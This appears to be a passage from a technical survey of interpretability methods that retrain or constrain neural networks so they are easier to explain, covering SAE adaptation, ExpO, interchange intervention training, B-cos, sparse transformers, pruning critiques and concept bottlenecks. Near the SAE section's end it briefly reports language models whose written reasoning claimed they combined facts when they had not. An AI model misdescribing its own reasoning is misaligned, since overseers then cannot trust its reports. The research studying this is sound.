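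The next layer accounts for most of the gain, which suggests a fairly simple correction rather than a reorganization of the model. Karvonen's experiments also suggest this. One of the small adapters mentioned earlier, a low-rank map placed after the SAE, gave about 60% of the improvement that came from fine-tuning the SAE. Karvonen recommends fine-tuning the SAE alone, which seems right for someone who wants to understand the original model, since it leaves that model unchanged.

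*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives another example of closer predictions without closer reconstruction. Researchers kept only some of the neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B. At first, this matched both the original model's predictions and the MLP's output less well than transcoders did. After they trained a linear map on the remaining neurons' output, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, but the reconstruction of the MLP's output was still substantially worse. The paper concludes that transcoders capture some structure that doesn't matter for the model's behavior.

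If the adapted model replaces the original, though, the gain from LoRA is real. Everything the later layers receive from that point passes through the SAE's features, with no error term that could carry hidden computation. The features can still have misleading names, and the layers on either side are as hard to interpret as before.

### Training for explanations that fit

The idea of changing a network to suit its explanations is older than SAEs. ExpO, a 2019 method by Plumb and colleagues, adds the error of local linear explanations, weighted by γ, to the training loss.

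Suppose a network's output near some input is a straight line plus a·δ², where δ is the distance from the input and a measures the curvature. If the method samples δ from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the best straight line has a mean squared error of 2a²σ⁴. Training can reduce this error only by reducing a, so the penalty removes curvature unless the curvature lowers the task loss enough to offset the penalty. Plumb and colleagues used σ = 0.5 in training and 0.1 in evaluation. By this formula, the same curvature produces an error 625 times as large in training as in evaluation.

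Explanations of an ordinary network and an ExPO-trained one were compared at the same randomly chosen point in a dataset of house prices. The explanation's error was 1.15 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the ExPO-trained one. The first explanation gave some weight to all eleven inputs listed, and the second to seven. The weight on one input, the share of poorer residents in the area, also changed from −0.3 to −0.5. The second explanation is simpler and more accurate, but it describes a network that works differently.

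Training directly reduces the error of such explanations, so a low error is not surprising. Plumb and colleagues therefore also asked people to use the explanations to change a model's prediction. Participants found this easier with the ExpO-trained model and preferred that model. This result is better evidence than low error that the explanations had become useful, though the task was simplified.

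ExpO's main practical problem is the amount of computation it needs when there are many inputs. A linear fit to d inputs needs at least d sampled points, and the computation grows with d³. A version that varies one randomly chosen input at a time needs less computation. It also improved the explanations, but usually by less than the full method.

### Training a network to follow a program

ExpO accepts any linear explanation that fits, whatever it contains. Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts from one particular explanation, a small program that the researcher writes in advance. It turns the interchange interventions described earlier into training examples. For a base input b, a source input s and a program variable V, it minimizes

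Σ Loss(program on b with V from s, network on b with V's units from s)

The sum runs over pairs of inputs, and researchers can add the ordinary task loss to it. Geiger and colleagues proved that if the sum is zero, the program is a correct higher-level description of the network for that variable, because the two respond identically to every swap.

Their two-unit network from earlier failed 6 of its 32 tests, including the one with base (0, 1) and source (1, 0). One training step on that test changes it to

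h1 = 0.5012·x1 + 0.05·x2

h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5512·x2

with the output "true" if 1.0231·h1 + 1.0256·h2 is above 0.9488. The swap now gives 1.08, and the network passes all 32 tests. But both weights of 0.05 are still there. The unit h1, which is supposed to store x1, still carries a little of x2, and training has only ensured that this no longer changes the answer.

In a larger experiment, an image network was given four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three it had to name. Certain digits never appeared in certain positions during training, and the test used exactly those cases. The network got 0% of them right with ordinary training and 94% with IIT. The share of swaps on which it matched the program rose from 21% to 95%.

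Most of that success depended on knowing that the program treats a digit the same way in every corner of the grid. Geiger and colleagues used this knowledge to also swap activations between different positions. Without these swaps, test accuracy was 0.09%. IIT can therefore give a network knowledge of the task that the researcher already has.

Their experiment with BERT is closer to retraining a finished network, because this language model had already completed its general training. BERT had to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Training on extra examples made from the program gave perfect accuracy, but the network agreed with the program on very few swaps. IIT reached nearly 100% on both measures when they matched the program's variable to layer 6 or later. This is good evidence that IIT can change a network's mechanism.

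On a navigation task, even with the best version of IIT, the network matched the program on only 8 to 12% of swaps in the two hardest tests. The researcher also has to decide which units should hold which variable. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses IIT in a model for people with type 1 diabetes, warns that different choices can give different results.

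Another weakness of IIT is that it never intervenes on units that have no counterpart in the program. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a network that should compute 3x + 2 in one of its three units. Suppose the first unit does so, while the second adds x to the output and the third subtracts it. The answer is always correct, and swapping the first unit's value always has the expected effect. But the explanation leaves out the other two units, and replacing the value of just one of them would change the answer.

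A stricter version of interchange intervention training (IIT) adds a loss that swaps the activation of a unit outside the program and penalizes any change from the correct output. Researchers used it to build small transformers with known circuits, on which others can test circuit-finding methods. In networks trained with ordinary IIT, some parts outside the intended circuit still had large effects on the output. The strict version mostly removed these effects. The extra loss covers only the task's inputs, so the unused parts could still become active on unfamiliar inputs.

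Strict training can also fail outright. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried it on 30 more small programs. It rejected 21 of the networks because they did not reproduce their program's behavior on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile, which left eight. The correct structure of these programs is known exactly, but nobody could write the program for most of what a language model does.

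### Making the removal of words a fair test

Some retraining prepares the model for a test of the explanation instead of fitting the model to the explanation. The test replaces the allegedly important words with a mask, a special token that means "missing", and is valid only if training has prepared the model for such inputs. An earlier solution was to train a new model on the masked text, but this tests the new model instead of the one in use.

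Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, made masking part of the final round of training. They left half of each batch unchanged and masked a random share of the words, from 0 to 100%, in each of the other examples. They still trained the model on the ordinary task loss. On 16 classification datasets, this did not reduce accuracy on unmasked text, although training took up to about twice as many passes through the data and was sometimes unstable on two artificial tasks.

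Masking every word tested whether the models could handle masks. The only information left is the length of the text, so a model should do at least as well as one that always gives the most common answer. The models did worse than that after ordinary fine-tuning, but not after masked fine-tuning. A statistical test on the models' internal activations also found masked inputs to be consistent with the training data in nearly all cases, though such a test can't prove that there is no difference.

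They could then compare explanations fairly. They masked the words that a method ranked highest, used the method to rank the remaining words again, and repeated this until every word was masked. A method scores above zero if the model's performance falls faster than it does when words are masked in random order. On short film reviews, a popular method that multiplies each input by its gradient scored −12%, so its rankings were worse than random. A method based only on the size of the gradient scored 40%. Masking each word in turn and ranking the words by the effect scored 171%. Scores above 100% are possible because removing words that support the right answer can push the model towards the wrong one, so that it performs worse than it would with no words at all.

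The last method unsurprisingly does well, since it measures nearly the same thing as the test. The ranking shows which explanations best predict the effect of missing words, and other changes, such as replacing a word with its opposite, could give a different order. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also acknowledge that they can't directly show that their training made explanations more faithful, because the test isn't valid on models trained without it. Even so, their training method seems worth using, because it takes little extra work and doesn't push the network towards any particular explanation.

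### Converting language models to B-cos form

B-cos networks, which come from computer vision, change the network's arithmetic so that it always provides an exact breakdown of its own output. An ordinary unit multiplies its input x by weights w and adds a constant. A B-cos unit drops the constant, gives w a length of 1, and computes

‖x‖ · |cos θ|^B · sign(cos θ)

where θ is the angle between x and w. At B = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. At B = 1.5, a unit whose weights match the input well, with a cosine of 0.9, still gives 0.85·‖x‖, while a cosine of 0.1 gives only 0.03·‖x‖. A unit can therefore produce a strong output only if its weights point in nearly the same direction as the input, which encourages training to line them up with patterns that matter for the task.

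Because there are no constants, the whole network's output equals W(x)·x, where the matrix W(x) depends on the input. Each word's contribution is its share of this product, and the contributions add up exactly to the output.

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted BERT and two similar models into B-cos networks. They removed all the constants, replaced the linear operations with B-cos ones at B = 1.5, and fine-tuned the pretrained weights on the task with its usual labels. The loss has no term for explanation quality, which comes from the architecture instead. Accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point on two datasets and by 4.2 on film reviews.

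A breakdown of a network's output can sum exactly to that output and still mislead, so it needs testing like any other explanation. For example, if f = x1·x2 and both inputs equal 1, one can treat x2 as the weight on x1 and credit the whole output to x1, even though removing either input would reduce f to 0. Attention creates the same difficulty, because a word can affect the result by directing attention to another word without contributing to the sum.

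When Wang and colleagues masked the most important words, the B-cos explanations caused a larger drop in the model's confidence than the best post-hoc explanations of ordinary BERT, by 14.6 points on average. But this compares two networks as well as two explanations. The scores for the post-hoc method LIME rose by 13 to 19 points merely because the network was a B-cos one:

| Explanation and network | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
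|---|---|---|---|
| LIME on ordinary BERT | 45.0 | 51.5 | 22.6 |
| Best post-hoc method on ordinary BERT | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| LIME on B-cos BERT | 58.0 | 70.1 | 40.8 |
| Best post-hoc method on B-cos BERT | 58.0 | 70.1 | 44.9 |
| B-cos explanation on B-cos BERT | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |

Comparing explanations of the same B-cos network gives an average advantage of about 9 points instead of 14.6. This is still a clear improvement, but some of the original difference is probably due to the B-cos network depending more heavily on a few words. These models also had no special training on masked text, so the test has the problem that masked fine-tuning was meant to fix.

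In one test, which used no masks, Wang and colleagues joined passages from different classes and measured how much of the credit for each class went to the passage from that class. B-cos explanations scored clearly higher than the best post-hoc method for ordinary BERT on hate speech and slightly higher on news, but about a point lower on film reviews. People also found the B-cos explanations easier to understand and agreed with them more, though that doesn't make them more faithful.

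The conversion changed some of the network's predictions. In the hate-speech data, 49% of test examples containing the word "black" had a positive label. Ordinary BERT labeled 53% of them positive, the B-cos model with B = 1.5 labeled 57%, and one with B = 2.5 labeled 74%. Wang and colleagues point out that better explanations make such a bias easier to find, but here the conversion also made the bias worse. A user should therefore check the converted model's behavior as well as its explanations. Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers, although the published version of the study also includes Wang and colleagues' first attempt to convert models that generate text.

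### Choosing the layers, the penalty and the network to use

Adapting a model to an SAE requires choosing which layers may change. If the layers before the SAE stay fixed, each feature keeps firing on the same text. If they change too, they can learn to produce activations that the SAE reconstructs more easily, but someone then has to recheck the feature descriptions. Chen and colleagues adapted all layers only for TopK SAEs, in which the number of active features is fixed. In JumpReLU SAEs, a feature fires whenever it exceeds its own threshold, so changes in earlier layers could switch on more features and reduce the loss by making the explanation longer. For these SAEs, they therefore adapted only the layers after the SAE. Adapting just the next layer gave most of the gain, so starting there seems sensible. It also leaves more of the original model intact.

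The choice of penalty determines what the network may give up for a better fit. A fixed weight such as γ is hard to choose in advance, because it sets a price for one kind of error in units of another. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, set a limit on the loss instead. They fine-tuned finished language models so that attention would pass information between as few pairs of tokens as possible, with a gate that can close each connection completely. Training then solves

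minimize the number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ

An automatic multiplier increases the pressure to close gates while the loss is below τ and reduces it when the loss rises above τ. Draye and colleagues set τ at 3.50 nats for GPT-2, whose original loss was 3.48, and at 2.29 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, whose original loss was 2.25. These limits allow the typical probability of the correct token to fall by about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo. After retraining, GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo kept 0.44%, and circuits for individual tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections between components.

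The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) identifies the need to fine-tune a trained model as the main limitation of this approach. LoRA was enough for OLMo, which reduces the resources needed. Draye and colleagues also penalized KL divergence from the original model, which made training more stable and helped preserve the original's behavior. Such a penalty makes sense whenever the new model has to substitute for the old one, because two models with the same average loss can still give different answers.

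The most important decision is whether to deploy the retrained network. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar insist that people should deploy the same model they measure, since otherwise the two may differ in ways that nobody has checked. A model adapted to an SAE would therefore have to run with the SAE in place, because retraining has adjusted its later layers to work with the SAE's copy of the activations. Any safety tests done before the retraining would also need repeating.

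If the original model stays in use, a circuit found in the retrained model is only a hypothesis about the original, and the researcher should repeat the key interventions on the original. Comparing interventions before and after training can also show what the training changed. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) reports this comparison for models trained so that their written reasoning would match their internal computation. On questions that require combining two facts, interventions on the internal computation had an effect in 61.2% of cases before training and 62.7% after. The computation had hardly changed, and the match had improved mainly because the models stopped writing that they had combined facts when they hadn't.

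## Training a network from the start with few connections or few active units

Retraining has to work with whatever structure ordinary training has produced. Some researchers instead restrict the network from the start, allowing it few connections, or few active units at a time. They don't decide in advance what each unit should represent, but they expect the network to keep concepts apart because it has less opportunity to mix them.

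### Softmax linear units

An early attempt came from Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinear function in the MLPs of language models. The usual function treats each neuron separately, but a softmax linear unit (SoLU) makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The factor after xᵢ is the softmax, which divides a total of 1 among the neurons and gives most of it to those with the largest inputs. Large values therefore suppress small ones, and the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0).

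The SoLU activation function favors storing a concept in a single neuron. A network could represent a concept as (2, 0, 0, 0) or spread it over four neurons as (1, 1, 1, 1). Both vectors have length 2. SoLU turns the first into about (1.4, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which has length 0.5, so the single-neuron version ends up almost three times as long.

SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more readable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the performance by adding a LayerNorm after each SoLU, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard size. From 10 million to 50 billion parameters, these models performed like ordinary models whose size was within 5% of theirs.

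To measure readability, members of the team spent one to two minutes on each neuron without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as readable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the readable share from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, which had 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. The team did not know why, but suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognize.

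The added LayerNorm creates a more serious problem. The softmax divides every activation in a layer by the same number, and LayerNorm cancels that division. A concept spread over many neurons can therefore return to full strength whenever nothing stronger is active. To look for such concepts, one team member sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Unrelated examples were much more common among the weak activations after LayerNorm than before it. This was an informal, unblinded check of one neuron, but the result is what one would expect if small activations were carrying other concepts. A researcher who looks only at the activations before LayerNorm, as the team did when scoring neurons, could miss them.

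Elhage and colleagues took the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence that networks benefit from superposition. However, they had originally added LayerNorm to improve training, which may explain some of the recovery. They later became more pessimistic about their readability score, because a neuron can have one meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly. The score is more likely to mislead when a network is designed to make strong activations cleaner.

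### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code with almost all their weights at zero. A neuron with only a few inputs and outputs is less able to mix concepts.

After every training step, the researchers kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually during the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight at zero could return if a later update made it large enough. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at most points in the network. A separate table gave the model statistics about which token tends to follow which, so the few remaining weights didn't have to store them.

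They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. Their pruning procedure gives every node an on/off switch, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switched-off nodes stay at their average activation. An optimizer adjusts the switches to reduce both task error and the number of nodes left on. The researchers take the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15 nats, at which the correct token typically gets a probability of about 86%.

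A circuit's size was measured by the number of its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model (one without forced zeros) with the same loss on ordinary code. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

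Allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improved both. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this as a challenge in November 2026. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, so the team doesn't expect anyone to train a leading model this way.

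### Closing strings and counting brackets

The most readable circuit closes strings. Python allows single or double quotation marks around a piece of text, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The circuit does this in two steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
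2. In layer 10, an attention head copies the second neuron's value from the opening mark to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

An attention head gives each token a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and copies mostly from the values of the tokens whose keys match. In this circuit, the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value. The query is nearly the same for any text, so it always matches the keys of quotation marks.

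The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Gao and colleagues checked the claim about the query by fixing it at a constant on all kinds of code. This raised the loss by 0.000026 nats, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero, so a constant preserves about 82% of what the query contributes. The circuit's four main components have 41 edges, and only 9 of them belong to this circuit, so these components may also have other functions.

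Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One channel marks every opening bracket, and an attention head averages the marks over all the tokens so far. A later head predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. But the average also depends on the list's length, so a long nested list can give the same average as a short flat one. For example, two opening brackets in 20 tokens and one in 10 tokens both give 0.1.

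The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. The unpruned model did fail on them, and the failures closely followed the strength of the averaged signal. The researchers also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

The explanation predicted errors on new inputs in the full model, which is much better evidence than a small circuit with a plausible description. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a related way but doesn't show that they have the same circuit.

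Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They think they might have found the string-closing circuit without knowing the task, but probably not the bracket circuit, whose six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Concepts in the harder circuits were still partly spread over several nodes.

### Bridges between a sparse model and a dense one

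To connect a sparse model to a dense one that people already use, Gao and colleagues trained the sparse model alongside the finished dense one, with a bridge before each attention and MLP block. One half of each bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half converts them back. Each bridge is in effect an SAE whose features are the sparse model's own activations.

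Besides the usual prediction loss, training penalizes errors in both conversions. It also runs inputs through mixed models that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalizes any difference between their predictions and the dense model's. This should make each block of the sparse model compute roughly the same thing as the matching block of the dense one. Each mixture switches models only once; trying every combination of a four-layer model's eight blocks would take 256 runs.

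The researchers tested the bridges on two hand-picked nodes. In the first test, they took the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and calculated how it would change if a double mark became a single one. They converted this change into the dense model's activations and added it there, which made the model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second test, they changed a channel that recognizes lines ending in a colon, and the dense model became more likely to write a colon after "return True", though the effect was weaker.

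These results show that a sparse model can help locate directions that matter in a dense one. They are weak evidence that the two models' circuits match, because simpler methods can also find a direction that changes an output. A better test would be to intervene on several steps of a circuit and check that the dense model responds correctly to each. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary and suggest training bridged models only on text about a narrow subject, such as deception or refusal, which would take less computation than explaining the whole model.

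### Drori's test of the pruning method

Pruning is an optimization, so it can create a circuit that the original model doesn't use. Earlier studies had taken networks with random weights and got good results on image tasks just by masking parts of them. In February 2026 Jacob Drori, then in the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeated OpenAI's experiments to see whether pruning was creating such circuits.

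Drori trained models on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks. Two of the tasks were to choose the right pronoun for a named person, and on these the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one. The third was to choose between a question mark and a period. On that task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits looked readable, but Drori found four reasons to doubt that they were faithful.

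The first was that pruning could solve a nonsense task. A typical prompt names a person and an action, and the model should continue with "he" or "she". Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for men and "when" for women. Training on stories would not teach a model this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes. The difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still few enough that a researcher could mistake the circuit for a real mechanism.

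Pruned circuits could also leave out important steps. In the original model, one attention head focuses on the person's name when the model has to choose a pronoun. In the pruned circuit, this head gives every token equal attention. The circuit still works because the remaining values are large only for names, so averaging them over all tokens passes on little else.

Some nodes changed their role after pruning. One was negative for female names in the pruned circuit, but positive for male names in the original model. Another detected questions in the circuit, but in the original model its activation at the end of a sentence did not show whether the sentence was a question. Labeling these nodes from the circuit would therefore give a wrong description of the original model.

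Many circuits failed on examples that the original model could handle. After a prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him". Drori pruned only on prompts that name a man and a woman. A circuit can solve these by finding the first person's gender, or by a shortcut, choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The shortcut fails when both people have the same gender, but the original model still succeeds on 81% of those prompts, so that model can't be relying on the shortcut. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. Of these runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those found only the shortcut.

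LayerNorm explains part of the problem. Pruning shrinks the activations, and the last LayerNorm scales them up again, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalized better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so this didn't solve the problem.

Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The models may contain small, faithful circuits that a better method would find. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their average. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful, although they would have required about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. The exact results may therefore not apply to OpenAI's circuits, but the general objection does. It is less worrying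 for the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted errors in the unpruned model, than for the average 16-fold reduction, which depends entirely on pruning.

### Random and adversarial ablation

A researcher who works on splitting a network's weights into components replied to Drori with a possible remedy. Pruning removes everything outside the circuit at once, so the removed nodes can have effects that cancel. Suppose three nodes add 2, 6 and −6 to the score of the correct answer. If pruning removes the last two, the total remains 2, and the first node seems to explain the whole score. But removing only the second would change the total to −4, and removing only the third would change it to 8.

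The proposal is to ablate random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets that an adversary chooses to do as much damage as possible. If those nodes don't matter, ablating any subset of them should leave the answer unchanged. This should also rule out the nonsense circuit, because a model with only a few nodes removed is close to the original and still answers "he" or "she".

If the adversary could choose a new subset for every input, it could exploit random noise and make even a faithful circuit fail. The researcher's team therefore makes it choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs. The method comes from other work, so it still needs testing on weight-sparse models. Drori recommends agreeing on a measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

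A circuit that can produce a model's output on its own might not be the only one that can. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits for 16 story prompts from a sparse model. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the 16 circuits gave the target word at least 95% of its original probability. Ablating the circuit usually reduced that probability, to a median of 12% of its original value. For a few prompts, however, most of the probability remained, which suggests that the model had another route to the same word. An investigator would need to find both routes to explain why the model chose the word.

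### Removing connections after training

Training a dense model normally and then removing most of its weights would take much less compute than training a sparse one from the start. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested this on vision transformers, which classify images using the same kind of layers as language models, by removing 70% or 90% of their weights and then training them further to recover accuracy. In the comparison, Zhang also addressed two of Drori's objections by judging circuits against the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, and by stopping LayerNorm from amplifying the remaining activations.

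After pruning, the circuit for recognizing a typical class had about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because the whole network had fewer weights. The circuits had slightly more nodes, 15.6 to 15.9% of the network's 74,160, compared with 15.0% in the dense model. They were no more separate from each other, and individual neurons did not become better at distinguishing classes. Without the limit on LayerNorm, the pruned circuits could have looked smaller.

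Zhang also checked that the circuits contained what each class depended on. Restoring the removed weights inside a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage that pruning had done to that class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. So Zhang's failure to find simpler circuits probably wasn't due to the method picking the wrong nodes.

Zhang's finding doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because Zhang removed weights after training, while OpenAI's models had to learn with few weights. Zhang suggests that sparse training can organize a network's computation in a way that later pruning can't, but didn't train a sparse vision model to test this. The study still gives a reason not to measure readability by counting edges, as OpenAI did, because removing weights automatically lowers the count. Drori counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits on two of three tasks,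 so the advantage of sparse training isn't just an effect of counting edges, although those circuits came from the flawed pruning method.

Another option is to rewrite a finished model's weights instead of removing them. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a weight matrix W with a product A·B, where both A and B are mostly zeros. Each unit between A and B connects a few inputs to a few outputs. The researchers choose A and B so that the product behaves like W on a small sample of activations. In GPT-2 and several Qwen models, the resulting circuits generally needed fewer connections than circuits of transcoder features to reproduce the model equally well. The method also used less than 1% as much data.

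If these results hold more widely, they weaken the case for sparse training as a way to get small circuits, because this method gets them from an existing model. It may have succeeded where Zhang's pruning didn't because it creates new units instead of keeping the old ones. But when Yan and colleagues replaced all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 at once, they had to fine-tune the nonzero values, so that version is also a retrained network. Fewer connections also don't guarantee that the new units have clear meanings.

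### Explaining individual weights

If weight-sparse training makes a network simpler, we should be able to explain its weights without first choosing a task and pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026). They set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where in a collection of text the model's predictions changed most. They then had a language model write up to 100 short rules, based on those places, for when the weight matters.

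To test a rule, they kept the weight only on tokens where the rule applied and removed it elsewhere, then did the reverse. A good rule should restore nearly all the performance lost by removing the weight entirely in the first case, and almost none in the second. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the rule that the current token is "import" or "from" restored 100% in the first case and 0% in the second. They excluded rules that applied to more than half of all tokens, since such a rule could pass by covering nearly everything.

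They kept the best rule for each weight and tested it on new text. The strictest measure used ten separate samples and required a reliably high average score.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
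| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most useful, because they have the same architecture and training text. It suggests that sparsity makes individual weights easier to explain, and it doesn't depend on the pruning method that Drori criticized. The first column also shows how misleading it would be to test a rule only on the text used to come up with it.

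Most nonzero weights had no reliable explanation, even in the sparse models. The absolute figures depend heavily on which language model writes the rules, but the four models ranked in the same order with every rule-writing model the researchers tried. The rules were simple programs that usually looked at only one or two tokens, so they would miss a weight that matters inside an open quotation or when a text is about a person.

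A rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give the example of a neuron in OpenAI's model that responds to numbers. Its nine nonzero input weights have separate rules for cases such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. These rules are more detailed than the label "detects numbers", but they don't explain how later layers use the neuron.

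### ParityTransformers and fixed directions

Researchers can also limit the number of active units while leaving the weights dense. The ParityTransformer, from *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026), does this with an SAE-like step before each MLP. The MLP receives only the step's reconstruction of the activation, without an error term, so it can't use anything the active features leave out.

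Building an SAE with a learned dictionary into every layer would take too much memory, so ParityTransformers use a fixed formula to calculate almost every direction from its index in the dictionary. The sign of each coordinate depends on a particular group of binary digits in the index. It is positive if the group contains an even number of ones and negative if it contains an odd number. For example, direction 5 is 101 in binary. A coordinate based on the first and third digits is positive because both are ones, while a coordinate based on the first two digits is negative because only one of them is.

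With a suitable choice of groups, any two directions have the same sign in about half of their coordinates, so they are nearly perpendicular. Mack and colleagues prove that the absolute cosine similarity between any two is at most 2/√d + 1/d, where d is the number of coordinates. For d = 2,048, this bound is about 0.04. The formula can produce more than four million such directions, and the model finds the relevant ones by searching a hierarchy instead of checking them all.

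These directions have no meaning when training begins. The researchers hypothesize that any set of nearly perpendicular directions will acquire readable meanings if the network can use only a few at a time. Korznikov and colleagues' post-hoc SAEs reconstructed activations less well when their directions were random and fixed, but a ParityTransformer can adapt to its directions during training.

Mack and colleagues trained ParityTransformer models with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and compared them with post-hoc SAEs and with dense models that had nearly the same loss. On three known circuits, they needed to edit fewer ParityTransformer features to change the model's answer. The advantage was smallest on the task that depends most on attention.

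The ParityTransformer was also slightly better at detecting concepts from a few features, scoring 0.80 against 0.79 and 0.77 for two kinds of SAE. It had almost no feature absorption, a fault in which a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one has replaced it. For example, a feature for words that begin with "s" may not respond to "snake" if "snake" has its own feature. However, its features were harder to describe, with automatic descriptions scoring 0.80, compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for the SAEs.

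So the features may be better for controlling the model but worse for understanding what it is doing. The larger ParityTransformer trained on 20 billion tokens, while the dense model needed only 3 billion to reach a similar loss, so some of the difference between their features could come from the extra text. A ParityTransformer also processes each token more slowly, and the researchers estimate that training one of this size takes 8 to 14 times as much compute in total as training a dense model of similar ability.

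The guarantee that nothing bypasses the features applies only to the MLPs. Attention still reads the full residual stream, so unexplained information can move between tokens and reach the output without passing through the dictionary. Mack and colleagues tried placing the same restriction before attention. The loss was similar, but the features seemed less readable, so they left attention unrestricted.

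## Training a network to compute through named concepts

The units of a sparse network and the directions of a ParityTransformer acquire their meanings during training, and someone has to work them out afterwards. With a concept bottleneck, the developer chooses the meanings before training. Training then matches the units of one layer to these named concepts, and the network has to make its prediction from that layer.

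### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divided a network into two parts. The first part estimates the concepts from the input, and the second predicts the answer from those estimates without seeing the input. Every training example therefore needs correct concept values as well as a correct answer, and training reduces

error in the answer + λ · error in the concepts

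where λ plays the same role as γ in the earlier formula for conformity training.

One task was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that doctors also use, such as bone spurs. Another was to identify 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 concepts such as "has a red wing". All photographs of one bird species share the same concept labels. A network could therefore recognize the species first and infer its attributes from that, so its concept estimates would be right even for a bird whose wings are out of sight. The X-ray labels describe individual images, which makes this shortcut much harder.

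The two parts can learn separately or together:

| Training | What the second part learns from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | The correct concept labels | In use, it receives imperfect estimates instead |
| Sequential | The estimates of a finished first part | The first part never learns which concept errors matter for the answer |
| Joint | The estimates, while both parts train together | The estimates can come to carry extra information about the answer |

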